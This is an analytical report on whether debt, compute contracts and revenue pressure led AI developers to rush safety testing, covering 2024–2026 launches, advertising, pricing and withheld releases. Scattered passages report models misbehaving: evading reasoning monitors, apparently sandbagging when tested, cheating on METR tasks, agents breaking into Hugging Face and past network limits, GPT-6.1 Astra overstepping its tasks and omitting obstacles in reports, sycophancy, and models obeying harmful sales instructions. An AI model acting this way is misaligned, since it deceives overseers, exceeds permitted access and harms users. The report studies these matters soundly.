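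None of these employees blamed debt or compute contracts. Most of them worked on safety or research, so they would have seen competitors' launches and product deadlines at first hand, while finance staff and a few executives negotiated with lenders and suppliers. A safety researcher could know a launch date without knowing that it was set to meet a payment due in the spring. Employees who saw both the payment schedule and the release plan would be much better witnesses, but none of them has spoken publicly about how the two are connected.

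## Launches from 2024 to 2026 with shortened or missing safety testing

Without inside witnesses, the order of events is the next best evidence. A compute contract can only have led a developer to shorten its tests if the developer had signed it, or at least expected to, before setting the test schedule. Most of the well-documented cases from 2024 and 2025 came before the contracts or debts that might explain them.

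The cases also differ. In some, testers had too little time. In others, the developer published its results late, changed an earlier promise, or released a model without a safeguard that critics thought it had promised.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and testers compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week despite employees' complaints. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

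The three people who described the pressure were anonymous, but a member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week. He thought a week was enough, but he accepted that the schedule was tight and said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

The team did more work than a week would normally allow because it had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Twenty testers can do as much in five days as four can in 25, but hiring more people doesn't give anyone longer to think about the results. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, that time for analysis would be limited.

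As a fallback, OpenAI also planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the tests found anything alarming. The results could therefore change which model OpenAI released, but the plan was designed to keep the launch date.

GPT-4o isn't known to have caused a catastrophe of the kind these tests covered. The best-known complaints concern its effect on users, including an April 2025 update that made its replies more flattering. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility for his death. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event on May 14. If they are right, competition explains the compressed schedule. Another week of testing for bioweapons and hacking risks would probably not have shown how the model would respond to a distressed teenager over several months.

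### Days instead of months for o3

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

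Critics also objected to OpenAI's choice of which models to test. The company had committed to checking whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for example on biological data. Such tests need special datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former employee called this bad practice because the public receives a different version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

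OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the smaller o4-mini on April 16, 2025. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had tested both "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools. It expected the models would have performed better with more testing effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest models*.

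The contrast between six months and a few days is probably exaggerated, however. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. It told the Future of Life Institute (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Some testers therefore had much longer than a few days with a version of o3, though not with the one that OpenAI released.

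Two days before it released o3, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. CyberScoop reported that a researcher at the security company SplxAI saw less of a distinction, because OpenAI's marketing kept comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o. A developer that decides for itself which models count as frontier models can save testing time by not classifying a model as one.

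### Late safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card (also called a system card) about three weeks later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described this first safety report as light on details. Google said it had tested the model before release and hadn't published a card because the release was experimental. Even if Google did test the model first, the public used it for about three weeks without being able to see the results.

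Google's parent company had about $95 billion in cash and securities that spring and about $11 billion of long-term debt, so its creditors had no reason to press it to release products quickly.

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card, and published one six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said soon after the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results then. Within days, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered questions on controversial subjects, and xAI changed its instructions. A tester asking ordinary political questions might well have found this before release.

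xAI had borrowed heavily by then. It had taken over about $12 billion of debt when it merged with the social network X in March, and it had raised another $5 billion of debt about a week before the launch. But it had also released its previous model, Grok 3, without a system card in February. Neither debt can have started the practice, though they may have given xAI less reason to change it.

### Claude Opus 4 and a changed promise

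The complaint about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on May 22, 2025, was that the company had broken a promise, not that it had tested the model too little. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in 2023 the company committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Opus 4 was the first model it released with ASL-3 protections, which it applied because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete reported that Anthropic still hadn't defined ASL-4 in the way it had promised.

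Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching a threshold, and that these were missing. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website.

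Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 safeguards, so the missing tests don't show that the model was unsafe to release. The tests would have mattered more for its successors, because without them a developer may find out late that a model needs stronger safeguards.

### Cases from 2026

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Each faced a different safety complaint.

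Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic could have waited, so this is a fairly clear case of a launch without a test that an outside expert thought necessary. Anthropic disclosed the missing assessment itself, and Apollo may have had other work to do.

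GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to add the misalignment safeguards that the framework required at this level. OpenAI disputed that the framework required them in this case. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented such safeguards for models it used internally, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (2026). This doesn't show that the missing safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex caused the break-in, but it makes the earlier dispute look like more than a technicality.

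OpenAI has also relied on one version's tests to judge another. Its system card for GPT-5.4 didn't cover the more powerful Pro version. The GPT-5.5 card did cover GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing on each answer. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes GPT-5.5 system card detailing safety testing and deployment*, OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's results as good evidence about Pro and tested Pro separately in some cases. This saves time, but if extra computing helps with a dangerous task, GPT-5.5's score will understate what Pro can do.

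OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions, Astra and Sol, on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, has sections on biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists SecureBio, Irregular, Sequitur Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) among the outside testers. There is no public report that testers had too little time.

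OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both new models were easier to trick into answering dangerous requests than before, so OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. thezvi suspected that Astra had underperformed on some biological tests because it recognized that it was being tested.

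About two weeks after the launch, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours for about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI tested it without the public version's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in September, had also succeeded in every run it finished. Further tests of GPT-6.2 in November would therefore have come too late to prevent the release of this ability.

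### How well outsiders can measure testing

Developers rarely publish when testing began and ended. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. GPT-4o's week of testing was about a quarter of that, although the code did not yet exist. miclchen found that Google had described the outside testing period for Gemini 1.5 Pro only as "a number of weeks". Such vague descriptions make it hard to tell whether testing periods have shortened across the industry.

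Employees may not know whether their company kept its safety commitments. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

When safety testing shrinks from months to days, the cause could be better tools or less human review, and the number of days alone doesn't show which. Suppose testers need 3,000 ten-minute runs to look for a rare failure. One copy of the model would take 500 hours, while 100 copies running in parallel could finish in five. But a person who spent ten minutes reading each transcript would still need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Another AI model can read most of the transcripts, if the testers trust it.

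Publication dates are an even weaker guide to whether testing was rushed. According to the dates in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR's report on GPT-4o came out 86 days after launch. Its report on Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 132 days after launch, yet nobody reported that Anthropic had rushed that model's tests. METR published its reports on OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5 on launch day. These gaps measure how quickly METR and the developers finished a document, which may describe tests run before launch, after it or both.

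Longer testing doesn't always produce a clearer answer. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI had provided the final model and a version without safeguards, so the uncertainty didn't come from a lack of access to the finished model.

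METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish because it had received confidential information. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on this information. So if an outside tester doesn't mention a short deadline, that is weak evidence that it had enough time.

### The launches compared

| Launch | Known testing | Missing, short or late | Company's response | Harm or fault found later | Nearby rival launches | What the developer owed |
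|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks, after rehearsals | Time for analysis; system card came in August | Did not cut corners; would allow more time | No catastrophe; complaints of harm to users | Google event the next day | Large compute contracts came later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | Tested before release, according to Google; no length reported | Model card three weeks late | Release was experimental | None known | Llama 4 and o3 within about three weeks | About $11bn of long-term debt, against $95bn of cash and securities |
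| o3, April 16, 2025 | Days for some testers; longer for early versions | Tests of further training for misuse | Automation helps; checkpoints are nearly identical | None known to follow from missing tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 in the previous weeks | $11.9bn CoreWeave contract signed in March |
| Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | System card at launch; no length reported | Promised warning tests for ASL-4 | Changed the policy in October 2024 | None known to follow from the change | Google event two days earlier | $2.5bn credit line signed the week before; most compute contracts came later |
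| Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | Tested for dangerous capabilities, according to an adviser | System card six weeks late | Changed the model's instructions after complaints | Looked up Musk's opinions | GPT-5 four weeks later | About $12bn of debt from X and $5bn of new debt |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | System card at launch; no length reported | Formal assessment by Apollo | Disclosed the gap | None known to follow from it | GPT-5.3-Codex the same day | About $105bn of minimum purchases and future leases at the end of 2025 |
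| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 5, 2026 | No length reported | Safeguards against misalignment, according to critics | Framework did not require them | None known to follow from it | Claude Opus 4.6 the same day | Hundreds of billions, mostly signed in 2025 |
| GPT-6.2, November 17, 2026 | Several outside testers; no length reported | No missing test reported | Adjusted refusals and strengthened safeguards | AISI found unexpectedly strong hacking ability | Claude Fable 5.2 that autumn | About $750bn of reported compute commitments |

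### Which came first

OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests in 2024, before it signed most of its large compute contracts, so any financial pressure to do so might have come from spending it expected rather than from those contracts. In March 2024, the press reported that OpenAI and Microsoft planned a supercomputer costing as much as $100 billion, and OpenAI would need investors to fund plans on that scale. It launched GPT-4o in May and raised $6.6 billion in October. The model's popularity presumably helped it raise the money, but nothing in the testers' accounts suggests that a funding round determined the launch date.

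Compute obligations could have added to the pressure to release o3 quickly, since OpenAI had signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave about five weeks before the launch. But that contract was only about 2% of the roughly $610 billion in reported contracts that OpenAI had with CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon by the end of 2025. OpenAI had also just agreed to raise up to $40 billion from investors led by SoftBank when it released o3. The sources who described the rush attributed it to competitors.

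Of the cases from 2024 and 2025, only Grok 4 followed heavy borrowing, and xAI had already released Grok 3 in the same way. Anthropic changed its ASL-4 promise in October 2024, seven months before it signed its $2.5 billion credit line. Google had no debts that could have pressured it.

Public evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI's testing did not become noticeably worse after it signed the large contracts, which weakens the case that fixed obligations shorten tests. In August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI ran the kind of further-training test that it had reportedly neglected before. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how OpenAI trained the models to behave as dangerously as possible and had outsiders review the method. miclchen found that GPT-5, released the same month, apparently had the longest documented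 testing window of recent models. Close to 200 outside partners tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the US government's request (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026).

This is only moderate evidence against the financial explanation. Models had become more dangerous and needed more testing, so OpenAI could have tested more than before and still tested too little. Governments were also paying closer attention. OpenAI might have tested even longer without contracts to pay for.

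Competition fits the dates better, but rivals launch models so often that most of the matches are weak evidence. Suppose a developer has four serious rivals, each of which launches an important model at random times, once every 90 days on average. The chance that at least one of them launches within two weeks of any given date is about 71%, compared with about 12% for a launch within one day. The Google event the day after GPT-4o and the two releases on February 5, 2026 are therefore better evidence of rivalry than the other matches in the table. Even these don't show that testing was shortened, because a developer may finish its tests early and hold the announcement until a rival's launch or event.

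Financial pressure is most plausible in the launch of GPT-6.2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled while it was trying to close a funding round, and that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI priced the model to win customers. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra and claims a better score than Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at 5% of the cost.

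Barkett and colleagues warn that a developer can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure if pressure changes which results it accepts. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because of how the model reported its work to users. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2, although it found both versions more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, and the two faults may not be the same. OpenAI's internal scores for both models, and the standard it set before seeing them, would show whether it fixed the problem or lowered that standard.

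## Advertising, pricing and engagement: how developers raise revenue

A developer that needs money can also earn more from the models it already sells. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff on December 3, 2026, that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's main measure of success. He tied the change directly to the planned listing, explaining that a public company faces closer scrutiny of its business figures. In extracts published in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026), he also tied it to computing, since more efficient models free machines for work that earns money. He did not mention payments to suppliers in those extracts.

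Time-discounting means money expected sooner counts for more. Brockman gave no rate, but at 100% a year, $100 expected in two years would count as only $25 today. Delaying every sale of a product by a month would lower its value by about 6% at that rate, and by 1.5% at 20%. Under the new measure, staff have a reason to avoid delay, but a modest one unless the product will soon be out of date. Brockman also asked staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years, which could disadvantage safety research that takes longer to produce results. But he promised to keep some long-term projects and told staff to resist commercial pressures that interfere with OpenAI's mission.

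### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI postponed its work on advertising in December 2025, when Altman responded to Google's release of Gemini 3 by telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Six weeks later the company announced that it would test advertisements. The test began on February 9, 2026, with adults in the United States who used the free version of ChatGPT or Go, its cheapest subscription.

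OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that advertisements help pay for the significant infrastructure that the free and Go versions need. Free users can turn the advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day, which means using less computing. The cost of serving free users rises with how much they use ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have this reason to sell advertising even if it rented all its machines by the hour and had no fixed compute obligations.

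| Date in 2026 | Annualized advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| Late March | $100m |
| End of August | $1bn |
| Early November | $2bn |
| November 30 | $3bn |

The March figure comes from The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* (2026) and the August figure from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Friar gave the other two, and Gupta quotes her remarks in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. She warned against overselling the last figure because it is based on a single day, Cyber Monday, when shops advertise heavily. OpenAI took in about $8 million from advertising that day.

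In April, OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). It will probably miss the 2026 target by a wide margin. Even if revenue rose steadily between the dates in the table and stayed at the Cyber Monday level throughout December, the year's total would be about $1 billion. A full year of advertising revenue at $3 billion would cover about 22% of the $13.5 billion operating loss that Landymore (2026) reported for a single quarter in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

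The $100 billion target matters more for safety because it shows how much more OpenAI may have to earn from each user. With 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is less than $2 per user, while $100 billion is about $83. Unless it gains many more users, OpenAI must show more advertisements, charge more for each one, or get people to use ChatGPT more. Friar said investors ask her first about trust and then about how OpenAI will make money from consumers, according to udn's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算*.

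OpenAI published rules for advertising in ChatGPT before it began showing advertisements. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised to label advertisements clearly, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and not show them to users it believed were under 18 or near topics such as health and politics. It also said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. The commitment to put trust ahead of revenue is in some tension with Brockman's memo, though a company can use revenue to compare projects and still refuse some of them.

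There is no public evidence that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it chose those measures itself, and users who didn't notice a slanted answer would still trust ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases, so OpenAI gains less from a long conversation than from one about something the user might buy.

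The rules may be harder to apply to Dots, an OpenAI assistant that acts without being asked and can make purchases. OpenAI doesn't use information from Dots to target advertisements, but it has not ruled out showing them in Dots, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. A label can separate an advertisement from an answer on a page of text, but when an assistant chooses and buys a product, the user may see only the result.

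### Subscriptions, price cuts and business customers

OpenAI first tried its Go subscription in India in August 2025, according to Willison (2026), and brought it to the United States the following January at $8 a month. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, twice as many as in February (Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), citing Bloomberg), but still only about 8% of its weekly users. OpenAI describes Go as a way to widen access, but it also earns both subscription fees and advertising revenue from Go subscribers.

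The price businesses pay to process text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, according to Morningstar data reported by Yeni Şafak. Competition is enough to explain the drop. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

Fixed compute obligations can make such price cuts deeper. Suppose a job needs $6 of rented computing and $1 of electricity. A developer that rents by the hour loses money if it charges less than $7, but one with idle machines that it must pay for anyway gains from any price above $1. Two developers in that position could push prices far below what they need to cover their contracts, much as distressed airlines cut their fares. This would apply to OpenAI only if it has spare capacity, and it doesn't seem to explain why Anthropic cut its prices, since Anthropic had more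 customers than it could serve at the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both concentrated on business customers. In March 2026, OpenAI's executives decided to drop "side quests" and focus on business users and programmers. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. The share of its revenue from its five largest customers fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third. Anthropic therefore depends less on each of them, which should make it easier to refuse a large customer's unsafe request.

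### Closed products and looser content rules

The first side project OpenAI cut was Sora, an app for generating videos, which it closed in March 2026. The Daily Upside put the cost of running Sora at around $15 million a day and linked the closure to OpenAI's weak finances. At that rate, running Sora for a week cost as much as ChatGPT's advertising was then on course to earn in a year. OpenAI also dropped Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, after six months of slow adoption and technical problems.

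Sora is a clear case of a product closed because of computing costs, but fixed payments don't explain the closure well. If OpenAI had already paid for the machines, closing Sora would save little cash unless something more profitable could use them. Financial pressure can lead developers to withdraw risky products as well as release them, and Sora's closure may have made the public slightly safer, because people can use video generators to make convincing fakes.

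Developers can also attract paying users by loosening content restrictions. In August 2025, Altman told the interviewer Cleo Abram that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, as an example of giving up growth for the sake of its users. Two months later he announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. He justified the change as treating adults like adults and did not mention computing costs or a stock market listing. OpenAI then postponed the change.

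xAI went further. In July 2025 it gave subscribers a flirtatious animated companion. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children, xAI at first limited image generation on X to paying users. Payment details make an abuser easier to identify, but the British government objected that xAI had turned a way to make unlawful images into a premium service. xAI tightened the restrictions within days, under threat from regulators in several countries.

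### The flattering GPT-4o update

A developer that wants people to keep using its product may train a model to please them. OpenAI did this in April 2025 and later described the consequences in unusual detail.

ChatGPT users can rate any reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In training, a model receives a numerical reward for each reply and learns to produce replies that score well. For this update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data, and all of these changes had looked helpful individually.

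A simple example shows how an added reward can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has the rest, the two rewards are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the honest reply until approval makes up a third of the total, and beyond that point it favours flattery, even if nobody intends it to.

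OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good. The company also compared a small share of users who had the new version with everyone else, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", as Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. But they had not specifically identified flattery, and none of the tests a model had to pass before release checked for it. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

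The update reached users by April 25. ChatGPT began to validate people's doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published its fuller account on May 2 and called the release the wrong decision.

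OpenAI said that it would add tests for flattery and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if its metrics were good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small changes. The rollback did not remove the whole problem. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the update made this worse.

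OpenAI's account does not connect the update to debt, compute contracts or a need for cash, and the company had just arranged a large funding round. The episode is better evidence that managers favour results they can measure than of financial pressure. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have prevented it, because none of them measured flattery.

### Rewarding people for coming back

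The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users who tried a flattering version of ChatGPT had been more likely to return every day, and that this helped persuade OpenAI to release it. The newspaper also reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, warned staff of severe competitive pressure and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal is compatible with OpenAI's later promise not to optimize for time spent, since a person can open ChatGPT every day and close it after a minute. But a target for daily users, like one for time spent, can reward a model for making people depend on it.

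How much harm this does is uncertain. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

Brockman's change of target could help or hurt. A lonely person who chats for hours on the free version adds to the weekly user count but may cost OpenAI more in computing than he earns it in advertising. He matters less when the measure is revenue, unless he subscribes. European law may limit the worst outcomes. On August 31, 2026, the European Union gave OpenAI four months to start identifying and reducing ChatGPT's risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, among other duties, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*.

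### Revenue from customers who break the rules

Anthropic sells no advertising, but it earns money from customers who break its rules. They accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic continues to charge these customers while it investigates them, before it restricts or blocks their access. Anthropic expects the share to fall as enforcement improves, and it told investors that the effect on its growth was uncertain.

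Some of these customers may have broken only commercial terms, for example by reselling access, so the figure doesn't measure danger. It also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch. A developer that looked less carefully would report a lower percentage, so a high percentage partly reflects how hard the developer searched for violations.

Stricter enforcement still costs money. If 6% of Anthropic's October run rate came from such customers, Anthropic would forgo about $93 million in sales by blocking all of them a week sooner. Its actual loss would depend on its spare computing capacity. Suppose it bans a customer who pays $1 million a month and uses $500,000 of computing.

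| Anthropic's capacity | Monthly cost of the ban |
|---|---|
| Full, with other customers waiting | Close to nothing |
| Rented by the hour | $500,000 |
| Prepaid and otherwise idle | $1 million |

Demand was strong enough in 2026 that Anthropic could enforce its rules at little cost. If demand weakened while its compute payments continued, every ban would cost it the customer's full fee when it needed the money. Fixed compute obligations could therefore weaken enforcement even if launch dates and testing stayed the same. Anthropic could help outsiders check for this by publishing how long it takes to block a customer after the first warning sign and how much spare capacity it has.

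### Models with instructions to sell

Businesses that build on a developer's model write their own instructions for it, which may put sales ahead of the user's safety. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models respond to such instructions. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping, in which the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the customer. They ran each scenario with five sets of instructions, ranging from neutral ones to an order to treat revenue as the only measure and leave out warnings that might put off a buyer.

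One AI model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the customer) to 10 (it fully followed the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted scores of 7 or more as catastrophic failures. The table gives the failure rates they reported under the strongest sales instructions.

| Model | Developer | All scenarios | Healthcare |
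|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Alibaba | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 41% | 54% |

In one conversation, Grok 4.1 falsely told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. None of the models became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew, and five became significantly less careful.

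Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the best performer, which raises a concern about possible bias. But two other companies' models also scored Claude models higher than the rest, by similar margins, and human reviewers largely agreed with the judge on a sample of 100 conversations. A more serious problem is that Petrova and Burden reported a 504% rise in the average score from a baseline of 1.08, which would bring it to about 6.5 and is hard to reconcile with failure rates of 41% or less. The large gap between the top two models and the others is probably more reliable than any exact percentage.

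The experiment tested models in simulated conversations, so it can't show whether a developer short of money would train its models to obey such instructions, or whether real shops write them. The two models that resisted best came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both already signed very large compute contracts. Google's model often failed, despite Google's ample income. Eight models of different ages and sizes can't establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that heavier obligations produce models that put sales first.

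## Releases delayed or withheld despite the cost

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra while it was seeking new money from investors. Financial obligations therefore do not always decide whether a developer releases a model. Developers have held back models or training on several other occasions since 2025.

These decisions differ in cost. A developer that pauses training delays revenue it might have earned months later, but can use the machines for something else in the meantime. One that limits a release to selected customers can still earn some revenue from them, while one that cancels a release loses everything the model would have earned. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but usually only the developer knows when a training run would otherwise have begun.

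| Case | Kind | Length | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Postponed release | June to August 5 | More safety tests, after an earlier delay for research | Released as gpt-oss |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Limited release | February to June | Hacking ability | Selected organizations got access in April |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Training pause | Two weeks; largest planned run on hold until August 28 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | GPT-6 Astra rollout began September 3 |
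| Anthropic's riskier training environments, summer 2026 | Training pause | Several weeks | Models reached outside systems during tests | Opus 5.5 released September 22 |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Postponed release | No length reported | Safety and security | Meta cited the delay in September |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | Limited release | From September 3 | "Critical" cybersecurity rating | Fewer restrictions for vetted specialists |
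| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Pause in training and tool use | Open-ended when announced | An agent got past network restrictions | GPT-6.2 released November 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled release | Permanent | Overstepped the limits of its tasks | GPT-6.2 followed 50 days later |
| Anthropic's next base model | Training delay | At least six weeks, November to January | Security and alignment | Anthropic may extend it |
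| Anthropic's newest models, November 2026 | Withheld general release | Open-ended | Safeguards need to catch up | Existing models stayed on sale |

### Cancelled and postponed releases

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of these cases, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI's own researchers raised the safety concerns. OpenAI apparently lost only the sales of its most capable model, since Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives a price for GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper version.

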